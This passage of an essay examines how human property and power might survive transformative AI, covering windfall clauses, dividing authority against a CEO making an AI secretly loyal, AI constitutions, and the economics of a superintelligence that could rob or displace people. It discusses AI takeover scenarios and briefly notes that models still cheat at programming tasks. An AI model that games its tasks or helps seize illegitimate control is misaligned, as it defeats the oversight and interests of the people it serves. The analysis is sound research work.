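Signing costs little today because a windfall is unlikely. In one example, a company has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, in a world economy of $268 trillion. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million. Discounting over all 41 years at their rate gives closer to $1 billion, but either figure is small compared with the possible profit.

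The low expected cost also helps to make the promise legal. American company directors must act in the company's interests, and courts judge their decisions by what they could have known at the time. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg share options in 2005, when the company was valued at about $100 million, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the clause would be permissible, as that grant was, because its expected cost would be low when the company agreed to it.

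A promise that is easy to make because it will probably never apply becomes very tempting to break if it does. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar argument in a critique that Cullen (2022) published as *Jan Leike*. He imagines a company with an $11 trillion profit spending up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape a contract that cost $10 million to draft, a ratio of a million to one. Even when McDonald's sued two poor campaigners for libel, it outspent them by less than a thousand to one.

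The $10 trillion figure is too high, since a company wouldn't rationally spend more than it owed. In a $268 trillion economy it would owe about $1.7 trillion, which is still 170,000 times the cost of the drafting. One reader objected that extra lawyers eventually stop helping, and the researcher Richard Ngo pointed out that those due to receive the money would also have trillions of dollars to gain by fighting. In the comments on Cullen's post, O'Keefe replied by suggesting naming one recipient with a clear interest in suing, making the company pay that recipient's legal costs, and turning the promise into a tradable security, which would probably be easier to enforce.

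These seem like good ways to deal with loopholes. They don't help against a company that can ignore a court, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause probably can't by itself stop a company from deliberately flouting it. A company might also sell its technology to a firm that never signed, shortly before the technology became extremely profitable.

Companies must want to sign a windfall clause, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds that they must find one another's commitments credible. A credible clause could make the race to develop AI less intense by making companies less afraid of losing it. But *A windfall clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* warns that the clause could have the opposite effect if chief executives decide where the money goes. A chief executive who can direct a trillion dollars to his favourite causes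 may be keener to win than one who would pass it on to shareholders. Letting shareholders direct the donations in proportion to their holdings would reduce the chief executive's incentive to race, but shareholders who already give to charity could cut their other gifts, and the clause would then achieve very little.

### People and machines that refuse

Companies can make a takeover harder by dividing authority over which instructions their AI obeys. A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* who argued that property would survive explained why the head of OpenAI would struggle to make its AI secretly loyal to himself. He would have to replace the alignment team with obedient, extremely competent people and have them retrain every important model, probably over months, without anyone in the company asking questions or telling the government.

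If such a plot needs ten people, and each has an independent 20% chance of refusing or reporting it, the plot has about an 11% chance of getting past all of them. If automation reduces the ten to three, the chance rises to 51%. But they may not act independently. Another reader answered that Stalin rose by appointing loyalists, and that a chief executive may have even more control over who holds the key positions. Dividing authority also doesn't protect against a plot that would benefit everybody inside the company. Employees who would never make their boss a dictator might still help their company keep all the profits.

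The AI systems could also refuse. Anthropic's constitution describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. The version published in January 2026 absolutely forbids Claude to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the people seeking it use a fair process and act openly, and whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account. Anthropic reasons that refusals by AI could replace those of the soldiers and officials it displaces.

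Under the same document, Claude must not resist retraining or shutdown even if Anthropic itself is guilty of extreme misconduct, though Claude may then stop helping. This is sensible while nobody can be sure that a model's values are sound, because people who worry about losing control of AI fear a system that resists correction. It also means that a determined company could train the refusal away. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models but does not fully cover some of its specialised ones. The rule should therefore work better against customers, outside officials and individual employees than against the company's own leadership acting together.

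The December 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, prohibited several steps towards a takeover, including mass surveillance and using OpenAI's models to erode people's participation in civic life. According to one reader of *On Owning Galaxies*, it also tells models not to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality", for example by whistleblowing. A model could therefore decline to join a plot without warning anybody. Another reader doubted that the models had absorbed such rules, since they still cheat at programming tasks.

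### When the strong gain by leaving the weak alone

Even if every enforcement device failed, an actor that could take whatever it liked might still leave other people with something, because robbing them would make it poorer. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies this idea to a powerful AI that cares nothing for human welfare but wants a resource that humans produce, such as zinc. The same reasoning would apply to a selfish human ruler who owned such an AI.

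Let S be what the ruler gets by seizing everything this year, s what it gets in each later year from people who have lost the means or the will to work, and T what it could get every year by taxing them. With δ as its discount factor, taxing is better if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

For example, if S is 100, s is 10 and T is 60, the ruler should tax rather than steal whenever δ is at least 0.44. Thompson expects an AI without a natural lifespan to be patient and therefore to behave like a "rational autocrat". He warns that training AI to care only about the short term, which some researchers have suggested as a safety measure, could make a powerful system more destructive.

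People would do even better if several powerful AIs competed for them, because they could move to whichever AI took the least. Even an AI with only one chance to rob people might trade with them instead. People could refuse to produce more than they needed for themselves, and the AI can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so it would have to pay them in advance to produce more.

All of this assumes that human work remains valuable. Thompson defends the assumption with comparative advantage. An AI that mines zinc better than any human may still leave the mining to humans, because its time is worth more on harder problems. But people need land, food and energy. If the ruler can use the same land and energy to run machines that produce more than the people did, removing the people is profitable. Suppose that seizing everything still yields 100 this year, but machines on the land produce 200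 every year after that. Collecting 60 a year in taxes is then worse than seizing everything at every value of δ, and the more patient the ruler is, the more it loses by leaving people on the land.

The other protections also weaken. Rival AIs have no reason to compete for people whose work they do not need, and a threat to stop working will not worry a ruler who wants nothing that people make. Thompson suggests that if an AI needed no human inputs, people could still pay it to limit the harm it does, because they would try harder to find the money as the harm got worse. But they might have nothing the AI wanted.

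I think Thompson's argument is convincing for a period when AI is powerful but still depends on human workers. But an actor is unlikely to have a decisive strategic advantage at that stage, because workers could refuse to cooperate. Once the actor no longer needs workers, other people would have to rely on its kindness rather than its self-interest.

### Whether anyone would honour a claim to a galaxy

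*On Owning Galaxies* argues that a winner is very unlikely to respect existing property, because property depends on somebody's power to defend it. The Aztecs had gold, for example, but the Spanish were stronger and took it. A chief executive with a superintelligence loyal to him would hardly step down just because his board had the legal right to dismiss him. Even an AI that formally respected contracts could probably persuade people to sign everything away.

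Guive Assadi takes the opposite view in an interview in episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026). He would give AI systems property rights so that they came to rely on the property system and had a reason not to wreck it by robbing humans. He argues in *The case for AI property rights* that theft can be unattractive even when it is easy, because everyone fears that if it becomes normal, "he may be next". Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a related proposal to give AI systems rights to make contracts and own property. They think that by default humans and AI systems would each do best to disempower the other, even though a conflict would be very damaging, and that these rights would give AI systems more to gain from peace.

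The fear of being robbed next restrains an actor only if someone might later be able to rob it. This fear could therefore help prevent conflict among many AI systems of similar strength, but a singleton would have nobody to fear. Strong parties can also respect one another's property without respecting anyone else's. The conquistadors used contracts and courts to divide the gold among themselves, but these did not protect the Aztecs. *On Owning Galaxies* predicts a similar outcome if many AI systems reach an agreement with one another, since humans would not be parties to it.

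A claim to a distant galaxy therefore offers very little protection against the winner. It could still help if several powers had to agree on who should settle where, because a published list of claims would give them an obvious starting point.

### Early deals and what people know when they make them

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse count power-sharing among the problems that people can't leave to superintelligence, because they think agreements to share power are feasible only if work on them starts before the explosion. Forethought's example of two countries with logarithmic value shows how much the countries could lose by waiting.

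| Leader's chance of winning everything | Least the leader would accept | Least the follower would accept | Units left to bargain over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Suppose the odds are even today, and both countries know that in a year one of them will have a 90% chance of winning, but not which one. If they wait, the 9,800 units will certainly shrink to 6,016. Forethought shows that this holds more generally. If both sides' estimates are reasonable, today's odds equal the average of the odds they expect tomorrow, and a move away from even odds shrinks the amount left to bargain over by more than an equal move towards them increases it. That amount should therefore shrink on average even if one side is already ahead. The leader has some reason to hold out for better terms, but the follower could offer it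 a slightly larger share to sign now.

Ordinary people might find it harder to make early deals. Two people could put money in escrow and agree who gets it if governments later auction the stars. But if governments instead give every citizen a share, most of a person's wealth won't exist until after the deal. Common-law courts generally don't let people sign away income from an arrangement that doesn't exist yet.

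Uncertainty makes early deals attractive but also dangerous. A government that signs before the intelligence explosion may misjudge what distant galaxies are good for, or rely on AI advice that it doesn't understand. It will also have to trust untested inspection methods and AI enforcers. Forethought suggests precautions such as letting a future AI model cancel a deal that was clearly foolish when the parties made it, or forbidding anyone to commit more than 10% of their eventual resources. It is somewhat optimistic that great powers could enforce a deal, but admits that their leaders may find the best methods too strange to use.

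A smaller deal might avoid much of the difficulty. The two countries could agree only that the winner will leave the loser a tenth of the resources, or 1,000 units. For countries with logarithmic value, this raises the certainty equivalent of the contest from 100 units to 3,000 and provides 87% of the benefit of an equal split. It also leaves most of the resources for people to decide about later, when they know more. The deal is easier to enforce than an equal split because the winner gives up less by keeping its word. A winner with logarithmic value would break the promise only if its chance of getting away with it was above 98.9%. Even a winner with linear value would need a 90% chance, compared with about 50% under the equal split.
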